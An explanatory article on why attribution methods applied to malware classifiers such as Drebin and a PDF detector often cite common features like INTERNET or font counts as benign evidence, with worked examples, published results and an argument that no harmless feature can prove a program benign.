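# Why explanations of malware classifiers highlight benign-looking features, and what this shows about what the classifiers learned

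## How malware classifiers work and how their verdicts are explained

A malware classifier is a program that labels other programs malicious or benign. An explanation method lists the features of a program that led to its label. When the label is benign, the list often consists of features that most malware also has, such as permission to use the internet.

### From a file to a row of numbers

Most such classifiers use static analysis, in which software reads a program's file without running it and turns what it finds into numbers. The standard Android example is Drebin, a detector that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Drebin*. An Android app comes as a zipped archive of files. Drebin collects eight types of strings from two of them, the compiled code and the manifest, in which the developer declares the app's parts and the access it needs.

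| Feature type | Taken from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | manifest | camera, GPS, touchscreen |
| Requested permissions | manifest | SEND_SMS, INTERNET |
| App components | manifest | the name of a background service |
| Filtered intents (system or app messages that the app listens for) | manifest | BOOT_COMPLETED, sent after a restart |
| Restricted API calls (calls to system functions that need a permission) | code | sendTextMessage |
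| Used permissions | code | the requested permissions that those calls really need |
| Suspicious API calls | code | getSubscriberId, Runtime.exec |
| Network addresses | code | host names, IP addresses, URLs |

Arp and colleagues made each distinct string in the collection a feature, which gave them roughly 545,000 features. An app's vector holds a 1 for each string that occurs in the app and a 0 for every other string, so it is nearly all zeros. A string counts as present even if it is in code that never runs. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) extracted the same features from newer apps and found them still competitive, though training on them took a lot of computation.

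*Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) describes the layout of the Portable Executable (PE) format, which Windows programs use. A PE file begins with a DOS header and stub, which are kept only for backward compatibility and carry no information about the program's structure. The PE header and optional header follow, and contain the information Windows needs to load the program. After them, a section table records where each section is. The sections hold the program's content, and the one named .text normally contains the compiled code. Compilers align sections to fixed boundaries, which leaves unused "slack bytes" between them. Anyone can also append bytes after the last section, in a region called the overlay.

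Some Windows classifiers work from features that people designed. *Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026) uses a dataset with nine families of these features, including header fields, section properties, imported functions, readable strings, and n-grams (short runs of bytes or of machine instructions). EMBER, another dataset, defines a similar set of features and adds statistics such as how often each byte value occurs. Other classifiers take raw bytes as input. MalConv reads up to the first megabyte of a file and BBDNN the first 100 kilobytes; both are convolutional networks, a kind of neural network that scans its input for local patterns. Packing compresses or encrypts a program so that its code unpacks only at run time. This hides the code from both kinds of classifier and also changes the sections, imports and byte statistics.

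PDF classifiers use the first approach. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt one that uses 135 features of document structure, such as the number of fonts, each reduced to 0 or 1.

### Labels, training and the score

A classifier learns from labeled examples, and a hundred thousand apps are too many to inspect by hand. Arp and colleagues sent each app to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus scanners, and counted it as malicious if at least two of ten selected scanners flagged it. They removed adware, which they placed in a "twilight zone", and kept 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones. Melis, Maiorca and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection*, used Drebin data with a stricter rule that required detection by five scanners for malware and by none for benign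 apps. Perasso and colleagues took the benign programs for their analysis from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation. The benign class, or goodware, therefore consists of programs that the scanners did not flag as malware or that came from a trusted source, and the label records no other property that they share.

Drebin's classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM). It gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features that an app has:

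f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x is the app's vector of zeros and ones, w is the vector of weights, and b is a constant called the bias. Melis and colleagues classify an app as malware if f(x) ≥ 0 and as benign otherwise. Training sets w and b so that the boundary f(x) = 0 separates the malicious training apps from the benign ones with as wide a margin as possible. A feature therefore gets its weight by helping to separate the two groups, whether or not it has anything to do with harm.

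The weights also depend on one another, which makes them easy to misread. A weight's sign may not match what the feature would indicate on its own. In the linear SVM of Melis and colleagues, for example, permission to receive text messages (RECEIVE_SMS) counted as benign evidence, although 38% of the malware requested it and only 2.4% of the benign apps did. Permission to send messages and other related features probably already raised the malware score, so the weight on RECEIVE_SMS could correct for them.

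A toy classifier with four features shows the arithmetic. Suppose that training produced the weights below and a bias of −0.1, and that an app has every feature except SEND_SMS.

| Feature | Weight | Value in the app | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEND_SMS (permission) | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| getSubscriberId (API call) | +0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| INTERNET (permission) | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| LAUNCHER (intent filter for the part that opens when the app starts) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

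The products sum to −0.1, the bias brings the score to −0.2, and the verdict is benign. With SEND_SMS, the same app would score +0.6 and be classified as malware. These weights are invented, but the two positive ones are realistic in size. Arp and colleagues report an average weight of 0.84 for SEND_SMS in one malware family, and averages between 0.49 and 0.64 for getSubscriberId in three others.

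Researchers test a trained classifier on programs that they did not use to train it. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of malware that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are malware. A false positive is a benign program that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign programs that it flags. Drebin reached a recall of 94% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Benign apps outnumber malware in its dataset by about 22 to 1, so these rates imply a precision of about 81%.

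### Attributions and their sign

An attribution breaks a verdict down into one signed number per feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of anything that could be credited or blamed for the verdict. For the toy app, the natural first choice of baseline is an app with no features, which makes the attribution the last column of the table. The subscriber call contributed 0.5 towards malicious, while LAUNCHER contributed 0.5 towards benign and INTERNET a further 0.1. An analyst asking why the app passed would see LAUNCHER listed as the strongest evidence that it is benign.

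Below, as in Melis and colleagues' work, a feature is positive if it supports a malicious verdict and negative if it supports a benign one. Warnecke and colleagues instead count a feature as positive if it supports whichever label the classifier predicted, so the benign evidence is positive in their pictures of a benign verdict.

Unlike the toy table, Drebin's explanations listed only evidence that an app was malicious. For each detection, Arp and colleagues took the features with the largest weights toward the malicious class and turned them into sentences for the phone's owner, such as "App uses hardware feature camera". Melis and colleagues instead ranked features by the absolute size of their contribution, so their explanations also showed evidence that an app was benign.

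In a linear model, a feature's attribution can be read from its weight. In a neural network or a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), a feature's effect depends on which other features are present, so no single weight gives its attribution. Explanation methods for these models differ in how they handle this dependence.

### Methods that use gradients

The gradient of the score with respect to a feature measures how fast the score changes as that feature's value changes slightly. In a linear model, it equals the feature's weight. The gradient alone is a poor explanation on Android data because many of the largest gradients belong to features that the app does not have. Melis and colleagues therefore multiplied each gradient by the feature's value, which sets the relevance of every absent feature to zero, and rescaled the results so that their absolute values sum to one.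 A random forest has no usable gradient, so they trained a smooth SVM to imitate the forest's verdicts, with over 99% accuracy, and explained the SVM's verdicts instead.

A gradient also describes only how the score changes very close to an input, where the score may be flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so it attributes nothing to the input, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

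Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

F is the classifier's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, one computes the gradient at 20 to 300 evenly spaced points on the straight line from baseline to input, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the change in the feature's value. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1.

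The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this property gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. In the toy app, the gradients are the same everywhere, so Integrated Gradients again returns +0.5, −0.1 and −0.5. These add up to −0.1, which equals the app's score of −0.2 minus the empty app's score of −0.1.

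The user still has to choose a baseline and a path. The baseline can change the result considerably; Perasso and colleagues used an "empty file" made up entirely of a padding symbol. When features are either 0 or 1, a straight path passes through impossible apps, such as one with three tenths of a permission. Mathematicians have shown that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies certain sets of reasonable-looking axioms, but as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, each of those proofs fixes the class of methods and the path beforehand.

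Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's output score and passes it back layer by layer. Each unit divides its share, called its relevance, among the units that feed into it, until the whole score is distributed over the input features. The total relevance is the same in every layer. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks that compute the same function can receive different LRP attributions. LRP also has a baseline, though a less visible one. Lundberg and Lee (2017) note in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that LRP amounts to comparing every neuron with an activation of zero.

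### Methods that change the input and watch the output

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME, which can explain a verdict without access to the classifier's inner workings. LIME makes many variants of the program's vector by switching off random subsets of the features that are present. It then runs the classifier on each variant and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. The coefficients of that model are the attribution. For an app, this procedure never adds features that were absent.

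SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payout fairly among players. Imagine learning an app's features one at a time and noting how the expected score changes at each step. The change that a feature brings depends on what one already knew, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

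M is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features without i, and f(S) is the average score when only the features in S are known. With four features, f must be computed for 16 sets. With hundreds of thousands of features, an exact calculation is infeasible, so Kernel SHAP approximates it with a regression like LIME's that weights the variants in a particular way. For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to w_i(x_i − E[x_i]), where E[x_i] is the feature's average in the background data. SHAP therefore compares an app with an average app, while the toy calculation compared it with an empty one.

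Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can differ even when the function and baseline are the same. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, as the inputs change from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between these points, where x₁ is always the smaller, so it assigns the entire rise of 1 to x₁. The Shapley calculation changes one number at a time and averages over both orders. The function rises only when the second number changes, so each number gets half. They concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

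Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) designed LEMNA for security classifiers, including one for PDF malware. They argue that LIME assumes the classifier's boundary is roughly straight near the program in question and that features act independently, and that these assumptions often fail in this field. Like LIME, LEMNA perturbs the input and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs, but its model is a weighted mixture of several linear regressions, which can follow a curved boundary. A penalty called fused lasso pushes the coefficients of neighbouring features towards similar values, so that a run of adjacent bytes can enter the explanation as a group.

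### Surrogate trees for the whole classifier

All of these methods explain one verdict at a time. To explain the whole model, Melis and colleagues averaged the attributions over all benign apps, all malware, or one malware family. They admit that averaging can obscure features that matter a great deal to a few programs. TRUSTEE, a tool by Jacobs and colleagues, instead replaces the classifier with a small decision tree, built from the trained model and its dataset to reproduce the model's verdicts as closely as possible. A person can read the tree from top to bottom as a series of yes-or-no questions about features. TRUSTEE also produces a report on how far to trust the model.

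Mohammed and Zhang, who applied TRUSTEE to Windows classifiers, worried that explanations change with the data sample used. They trained each classifier five times on samples with as little overlap as possible, collected the features that TRUSTEE scored above zero each time, and then examined the files to see which bytes those features represented. They needed this last step partly because TRUSTEE's importance scores have no sign. A high score means that the tree relies on the feature, but one has to follow the branches to see whether the feature's presence leads towards malicious or benign.

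## What explanations of benign verdicts were found to show

In a 2020 security conference paper, Warnecke and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four neural networks that detect malware or software flaws, to find out which method an analyst should use. After scoring the methods, they read the explanations as an analyst would. The explanations of malicious verdicts mostly made sense to them, but those for several benign Android apps pointed to features that malware often has too.

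### The four networks

They rebuilt four published systems and trained them on the original data.

| System | Input | Data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Drebin's string features | 129,013 Android apps, about 96% benign | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| Mimicus+ | 135 yes-or-no features of a PDF file | 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious files | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| DAMD | the full sequence of instructions in an Android app | 863 benign and 1,260 malicious apps | 96.7% | 92.4% |
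| VulDeePecker | snippets of C and C++ source code | 39,757 snippets, 10,444 with a vulnerability | 83.7% | 80.2% |

Drebin+ keeps Drebin's features but replaces the linear SVM with a network that has two hidden layers of 200 units each. DAMD is a convolutional network whose largest input has about 530,000 instructions. VulDeePecker detects programming errors rather than malware, but it matters below because its explanations led to a follow-up experiment, and the Android explanations did not.

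The six methods were Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP, which use a network's parameters, and LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, which do not. Warnecke and colleagues compared the ten features each method ranked highest for the same input and found that the lists differed considerably, so an analyst could not choose a method arbitrarily.

### How they scored the methods

The main score, descriptive accuracy, tests whether the network really depends on the features that a method ranks highest. One sets the k most relevant features of a program to zero, runs the network again, and reads off the score of the class that it originally predicted:

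DA_k(x, f) = f(x with its k most relevant features set to 0)_c

Here c is the original class. Suppose a network gives an app a benign score of 0.99. If removing the ten features the method picked lowers the score to 0.2, the verdict depended on those features. If the score only drops to 0.98, the method picked the wrong ones. Warnecke and colleagues repeated this for increasing k and measured the area under the resulting curve, so a smaller area is better.

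They also measured stability by explaining each input three times with the same method and calculating what share of the top ten features (the top 50 for DAMD) two runs had in common. A stability of 1 means the lists were identical.

| Method | Accuracy area: Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | Stability: Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
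| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.480 | 0.446 | 0.040 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.421 | 0.304 | 0.016 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.257 | 0.411 | 0.007 |

Integrated Gradients and LRP performed best overall. Most apps in Drebin+ are benign, so most of the apps behind these averages presumably are too. The low area for Integrated Gradients therefore suggests that the features it lists for a benign app do support the verdict, even if they look ordinary.

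Deleting many features in this test produces an input that no longer resembles the network's training data, and the score may change for that reason alone. Warnecke (2024) cites this warning from Hooker and colleagues in *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning*, the doctoral thesis that extends the study. Hooker and colleagues recommend retraining the network without the features and measuring how much its performance drops.

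LIME, SHAP and LEMNA have poor stability scores. The best score, 0.48, means that two runs of LIME on the same app share about five of their top ten features. On DAMD, the lists have almost nothing in common. These methods draw random variants of the input, so their results change from run to run. The other three methods repeat a fixed calculation, so they always score 1.

That perfect score applies to a single trained network, though. According to *Toward Trustworthy Deep Learning in Security*, networks for security tasks can focus on quite different parts of many samples after retraining with the same data and settings, while still giving the same answers. Warnecke and colleagues also trained new networks to imitate the verdicts of Drebin+ and Mimicus+, then explained the originals and the imitations with LRP. The lists of top-ten features overlapped by about 0.7 for Drebin+ and 0.55 for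 Mimicus+. So some of the features in an explanation probably reflect the particular network more than the programs.

### What marked an Android app as benign

Three features characterized several benign apps in Drebin+: the touchscreen hardware feature, the LAUNCHER intent filter, and the INTERNET permission. For one of these apps, the Gradients method attributed the benign verdict to all three. The app's other features were hardly more informative: a call to WebView (which displays web pages), the MAIN intent filter, a screen called ".Main", and the address of a world-clock website. The 2020 paper captions this example as FakeInstaller malware, but its text calls the app benign, and Warnecke corrected the caption in his thesis.

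Warnecke and colleagues note that all three features occur frequently in both classes and are "not particularly descriptive for benignity". They give no percentages, so it is unclear how much the features' frequencies differ between the classes. They add that benign evidence is hard to interpret because benignity is hard to define, and conclude that the three features together form an artifact in the dataset.

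Warnecke returned to Drebin+ in 2024 with a more systematic way of choosing which explanations to read. He calculated LRP explanations for the training apps, then picked typical ones, which lie close to many others, and unusual ones, which lie far from the rest. Touchscreen and LAUNCHER again counted as evidence against malice, both in typical malware and in typical benign apps. MAIN, which an app declares together with LAUNCHER for its opening screen, replaced INTERNET as the third feature on his list. In one of his two malware examples, INTERNET was among the strongest evidence for a malicious verdict, just below SEND_SMS. So INTERNET can count towards a benign verdict for one app and a malicious verdict for another.

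### What marked an app as malicious

Explanations of malicious verdicts were much easier to interpret. SEND_SMS, READ_PHONE_STATE and the call getSimCountryIso, which reads the country code of the SIM card, consistently received high scores in Drebin+. These features fit what common Android malware did at the time. FakeInstaller, for example, makes money by secretly sending text messages to premium numbers. An analyst who sees SEND_SMS at the top of a list of features can check where the app sends messages and to whom.

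DAMD gives a more striking example because its only input is instructions. Warnecke and colleagues examined three malware families whose behaviour other analysts had already documented. Integrated Gradients and LRP highlighted the same sequence in every sample of one family, GoldDream. The sequence begins with a method call, a step that stores the result, and a test for zero. Each of these instructions is about as ordinary as INTERNET and would look harmless in a list. But the sequence is part of a method that intercepts incoming text messages and phone calls and saves the details to files, which the malware later sends to a server.

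For the other two families, the highlighted code also led to harmful functions. In DroidDream, it led to two methods of the service that the malware installs after taking control of a phone, and in DroidKungFu, to the class that holds the exploit's decryption routine. Sparse explanations made this work feasible. For one GoldDream app, LRP left 14 instructions above a relevance of 0.2 (on a scale from −1 to 1), while LEMNA left 2,048.

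The contrast with benign apps is less complete than it sounds, because Warnecke and colleagues used only malicious apps to guide their reading of DAMD. They could check the highlighted code against documentation of what GoldDream does, but there is no similar description of which part of a benign app makes it benign.

### Why some methods return nothing for benign apps

For the app with the world-clock address, SHAP gave every feature a relevance of zero. Warnecke and colleagues call such an explanation degenerate, and they call a method complete if it never produces one. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP are complete, while LIME, SHAP and LEMNA produce degenerate explanations, mostly for benign programs.

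The toy classifier from the previous section shows why. It gave SEND_SMS a weight of +0.8, getSubscriberId +0.5, INTERNET −0.1 and LAUNCHER −0.5, with a bias of −0.1. An app with only INTERNET and LAUNCHER scores −0.7, so the classifier labels it benign. A method like LIME can switch off INTERNET, LAUNCHER or both, which gives scores of −0.6, −0.2 and −0.1, all still benign. If the method uses only the verdicts, it fits a linear model to identical values, and the best fit gives both features a coefficient of zero.

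An app with all four features scores +0.6 and is classified as malware. Of its 16 variants, six are classified as benign, including the one that lacks only SEND_SMS. Here the variants' classifications differ, and the regression will attribute most of that difference to SEND_SMS.

The real data show the same imbalance. According to Warnecke and colleagues, a few features make a sample malicious, while a large variety of features can make it benign. Switching off features at random therefore often removes what made a program malicious, but seldom makes a benign program look malicious. Ideally, about half of the variants produced this way would fall into the opposite class, but in their experiments 5% was sometimes enough. In Drebin+, only 31% of the benign samples reached 5%, compared with 97.1% of the malicious ones. (The paper also gives 24.2% and 32.6% for the benign samples, but only 31%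 is consistent with its report that 66.3% of all Drebin+ samples fell short.) In DAMD, 5.9% of the benign apps and 94.8% of the malicious ones reached the threshold. The gap was smaller in Mimicus+, where 73.5% of the benign samples and 98.9% of the malicious ones reached it.

These figures count samples with too few opposite verdicts, which is not quite the same as counting empty explanations. How badly a method fails also depends on what the classifier returns. In the toy example, a regression on the raw scores would recover the weights of −0.1 and −0.5 exactly. But a neural network usually returns a probability close to 1 for the class it predicts, and if that probability barely changes, it is hardly more informative than the verdict.

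SHAP's weak descriptive accuracy on Drebin+ probably has the same cause. If an explanation consists of zeros, its "top ten" features are arbitrary, and deleting them will seldom change the classifier's output. The observation about touchscreens and launchers therefore comes mainly from methods that use the network's parameters. An analyst with only LIME or SHAP might have seen no features for many of these apps.

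### What the PDF classifier relied on

For Mimicus+, Warnecke and colleagues did publish how common the important features are in each class. They used Integrated Gradients to find the features that most often ranked near the top. The last column below is the likelihood ratio, calculated here from their percentages. It is the percentage of malicious files that have the feature divided by the percentage of benign files that have it, so a ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both.

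| Feature | Pushes towards | Benign files | Malicious files | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| count_font (fonts) | benign | 98.4% | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| producer_mismatch (metadata on the producing software) | benign | 97.5% | 16.6% | 0.17 |
| pdfid1_num (digits in a file identifier) | benign | 81.5% | 2.8% | 0.03 |
| title_num (digits in the title) | benign | 68.6% | 4.8% | 0.07 |
| title_uc (capital letters in the title) | benign | 68.6% | 4.8% | 0.07 |
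| pos_eof_min (position of an end-of-file marker) | benign | 100.0% | 93.4% | 0.93 |
| count_javascript | malicious | 6.0% | 88.0% | 14.7 |
| count_js | malicious | 5.2% | 83.4% | 16.0 |
| count_action (actions the file can trigger) | malicious | 16.4% | 73.8% | 4.5 |
| createdate_tz (time zone of the creation date) | malicious | 85.5% | 99.9% | 1.17 |
| count_trailer (trailer sections) | malicious | 89.3% | 97.7% | 1.09 |
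| count_endobj (markers that end an object) | malicious | 100.0% | 99.6% | 1.00 |
| pos_page_avg (average position of pages) | malicious | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.00 |

Unlike the touchscreen feature, most of the benign evidence here is useful for telling the classes apart in this dataset. Nearly every benign PDF in the collection has fonts, but only a fifth of the malicious ones do, so count_font separates the classes well. Digits in the identifier separate them even better. These features look trivial, and they may fail on other collections.

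On the malicious side, the two JavaScript counts dominate, which makes sense because malicious PDFs often use JavaScript to run their attack. Warnecke and colleagues were still not satisfied, since an attacker could evade the classifier by avoiding or disguising JavaScript. The list also contains features they could hardly connect with security, such as count_trailer and count_box_letter (the number of page boxes in US letter format), which they call artifacts.

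Features with a ratio near 1 differ in how informative they are. Every file in the dataset has the page-position feature, so its presence cannot help to tell the classes apart. The end-of-file feature appears in every benign file and in all but 6.6% of the malicious ones. Its presence is therefore weak evidence of a file's class, but every file in the dataset that lacks it is malicious.

In his thesis, Warnecke repeated the ranking with LRP. The five features he lists for each class all appear in the table above, so this result does not depend on Integrated Gradients. He blames some of the odd features on the encoding. Mimicus+ reduces counts and positions to 0 or 1, so the network receives the same value for a file with one trailer as for a file with ten.

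Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, trained another network on the same 135 features and applied eight explanation methods to malicious PDFs. As in the earlier results, the explanations highlighted features that look irrelevant, including the PDF version, digits in the keywords and count_box_letter. Also as before, four related methods, including Integrated Gradients, produced similar rankings, while LIME, SHAP and a method that blanks out single features gave very different ones.

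The details differed between the two studies. The JavaScript counts made the top ten only for Gradients and LIME, and Integrated Gradients ranked the position of images first. Bhusal and colleagues also treat the end-of-file feature as a key sign of malware, although it was benign evidence in the ranking by Warnecke and colleagues. The two networks may have learned different things, or the two groups may have encoded positions differently. Either way, the list of top features for a PDF classifier changes with the network. Bhusal and colleagues explained only malicious files, so their experiment provides no evidence about benign verdicts.

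### Three meanings of "benign-looking"

It is easy to call both count_font and count_trailer "benign-looking", but the words then mean different things.

The sign of a feature's attribution shows whether the feature *pushes towards benign*, which describes how the classifier uses it. In Mimicus+, count_font and pos_eof_min both push towards benign, though the likelihood ratio of count_font is far from 1 and that of pos_eof_min is close to 1.

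A feature may be *equally common in both classes*, which one can check by counting in the dataset, without any classifier. The feature pos_page_avg is equally common in both, count_endobj is roughly so, and both push towards malicious. According to Warnecke and colleagues, touchscreen, LAUNCHER and INTERNET are common in both classes of the Drebin data, but without percentages one cannot tell how close to equal they are. These three were puzzling because they also push towards benign.

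Finally, a feature may *look harmless to an analyst and yet push towards malicious*, as count_trailer does. Whether it looks harmless depends on the analyst. Bhusal and colleagues showed their rankings to a security expert with more than ten years of experience, who would only use the methods that ranked the average position of images first. The expert also found the feature author_dot, which SHAP highlighted, interesting as a possible indicator of malware they had not considered before. To another reader, the position of images might seem as irrelevant as the number of trailers. One interview cannot settle who is right, but it shows that calling a feature "unrelated to security" is a judgement, unlike its sign and frequency, which are measured.

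The three meanings need different checks. Someone who finds INTERNET in an explanation should first look at its sign, since the feature can support either verdict, and then count how often it occurs in each class. It helps to ask whether the feature has anything to do with harm only after those two checks.

### Whether anyone tested the artifact claim

Warnecke and colleagues concluded that touchscreen, LAUNCHER and INTERNET form an artifact because the three features were common in both classes and so, in their judgment, could not describe benignity. They do not report removing the features from the data and retraining Drebin+ to see what changed. The thesis makes the same argument, with MAIN in place of INTERNET, and reports no such experiment either.

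Measuring descriptive accuracy involves removing the features that an explanation lists, which shows whether a trained network uses them. A network would use an artifact as well as genuine evidence, so a falling score does not show which of the two a feature is.

Warnecke did go further with VulDeePecker. The explanations often highlighted brackets, commas and placeholders for numbers; an opening bracket was among the ten most important tokens in 61.1% of the snippets. This led him to suspect that the network merely combined such tokens and ignored the order of the code. To check, he trained a simple logistic regression on runs of three tokens, which captures no ordering beyond those runs. It had about one-eighteenth of the network's parameters. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, it found 96.1% of the vulnerable snippets, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker. From this comparison, he concluded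 that the network probably made no use of the longer sequence.

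## Why few features can be tied to being benign

Benignity is hard to define, as Warnecke and colleagues noted, partly because one harmful act makes a program malicious, however many harmless things it also does.

### The argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A program is malicious if it does at least one harmful thing, and benign only if it does none.
2. A malicious program can include any harmless function that a benign program has.
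3. So the presence of a harmless function never guarantees that a program is benign. It can only make this more likely.

The first premise has the same form as a standard assumption in multiple-instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which each label applies to a whole set of items. Under this assumption, as defined in *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning* (2019), every item in a negative set is negative, and a positive set has at least one positive item. *DetectBERT* (2024) applies multiple-instance learning to Android malware, treating each app as a set and its classes of code as the items.

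Confirming a negative label takes more work than confirming a positive one. *On the Complexity of One-class SVM for Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) notes that one has to check every item to confirm that a set is negative, but can stop at the first positive item to confirm that it is positive. This difference seems to affect people who classify programs. In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (2023), Aonzo, Han and colleagues had 110 people judge 20 Windows programs from reports on each file and what it did when run. The 38 experts misjudged on average 26% of the benign programs and 15% of the malicious ones. The 72 novices misjudged 43% and 25%.

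Aonzo and colleagues also report that experts looked at more features when they misjudged benign programs (17.4, against 14.8 for malicious ones). This is weaker support because each report had only 15 groups of features, so these figures are presumably totals over several programs, and the experts misjudged more benign programs than malicious ones.

One of the benign programs, WinDirStat, shows how much disk space files take up. Its report lists many file operations, as a report on ransomware would, but WinDirStat only reads files. The absence of writes is the evidence that it is benign, yet both machine-learning models in the study classified it as malicious. LIME's explanations list only features that a program has, so they cannot include a missing feature as the reason for a benign verdict.

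Malware that includes useful functions is common enough to have a name, the Trojan horse, which Tampere University's *Malware* describes as a program that has, or appears to have, some useful functionality alongside a harmful function. Static features are even easier to add than functions, because the added code never has to run. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that an attacker can alter almost any static feature by bloating the program, for example with useless sections or system calls. Removing features can be harder. An attacker needs the source code to remove an imported function, and someone who rents malware may not have it.

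The conclusion applies to features that describe part of a program. A hash identifies the whole file and changes if anything is added to it. If an analyst has already cleared that exact file, a matching hash is as reliable as the analyst's verdict, but it is no help with any other file. A missing feature can also rule out one kind of harm. An app without permission to send text messages, for example, cannot use the restricted call that sends them, but it is benign only if it is also free of every other kind of harm.

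Some classifiers are designed so that the presence of a feature can count only towards a malicious verdict. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained classifiers whose weights cannot be negative. In the linear case, w·x is then never below zero, so a benign verdict is possible only if the bias b is negative. The classifier labels a program benign by default, and malicious only if w·x ≥ |b|.

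Suppose the toy classifier from earlier kept its weights of +0.8 for SEND_SMS and +0.5 for getSubscriberId, but had weights of zero for INTERNET and LAUNCHER and a bias of −0.6. An app with only INTERNET and LAUNCHER would score −0.6, the same as an app with no features. All its attributions would correctly be zero, because the app is benign by default.

Fleshman and colleagues expect this restriction to reduce accuracy on most problems, since the classifier can no longer use features typical of benign programs. Those features help it classify programs even though they don't prove that a program is benign.

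### Hard cases

Remote administration tools cast doubt on the first premise. TeamViewer lets someone control a computer remotely, as a back door does. In *Multiple Instance Learning for Malware Classification*, Stiborek, Pevný and Rehák (2017) found that most of the benign programs their detector flagged were utilities like TeamViewer, which install themselves into system directories without any user interaction. The textbook *Computer Security and the Internet* shows that what counts as malware depends on context as well as functionality, using the example of an SSH server, a program for logging in remotely. An administrator may install one to maintain a machine, while an intruder may install the same program to get back in. Similarly, *Virus-MNIST* (2021) notes that the same code for downloading files can be harmless or malicious depending on the website it contacts.

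The first premise therefore has to be about what a program does in a particular setting. The asymmetry still holds, but static features look less reliable, because two identical files can need different labels in different settings.

Suspicious features can mislead too. Aonzo and colleagues wrote a harmless tool that opens websites when the user presses certain keys. It intercepts keystrokes with a technique that some keyloggers also use, and more than half of the experts called it malicious. So a suspicious feature, like a harmless one, is usually only statistical evidence. But it can lead an analyst to an act that proves the program malicious, such as sending recorded passwords to a stranger, while a harmless feature cannot lead to an act that proves a program benign.

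People disagree about whether adware counts as harmful. Arp and colleagues left it out of their dataset, while Aonzo and colleagues counted their adware sample as malware. Slashdot's *When Does Software Start Becoming Malware?* describes how Oracle's Java installer included the Ask.com toolbar by default. Oracle dropped the toolbar after Microsoft adopted a definition of malware that covered it. A new definition changes the list of harmful acts, but the premise holds for any fixed list.

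A clear consent screen is arguably a feature whose presence helps to make adware benign, since people may judge adware on balance and let clear consent make up for some nuisance. But the screen excuses only what the user agreed to, so a program that also steals passwords is still malicious.

A legitimate app with a malicious library added is the clearest case for the second premise. It also fits a definition from NIST, the US standards institute, quoted in Zeltser's *What is Malware?*: a program "covertly inserted into another program" to do damage. Suppose a weather app has INTERNET and LAUNCHER, so the original toy classifier gives it −0.7. Its developer then adds an advertising library that reads the subscriber's identity with getSubscriberId and secretly sells it. The score rises to −0.2, so the classifier still labels the app benign. The app still has LAUNCHER and INTERNET, which belong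 to its harmless part.

### What a feature's frequency can show

If a feature cannot prove that a program is benign, how strong can the evidence be? The likelihood ratio, used above for the PDF features, measures this:

LR = P(feature | malicious) / P(feature | benign)

A ratio below 1 makes the feature benign evidence. Bayes' rule shows how the ratio changes the odds, meaning the number of malicious programs for each benign one:

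odds after seeing the feature = odds before × LR

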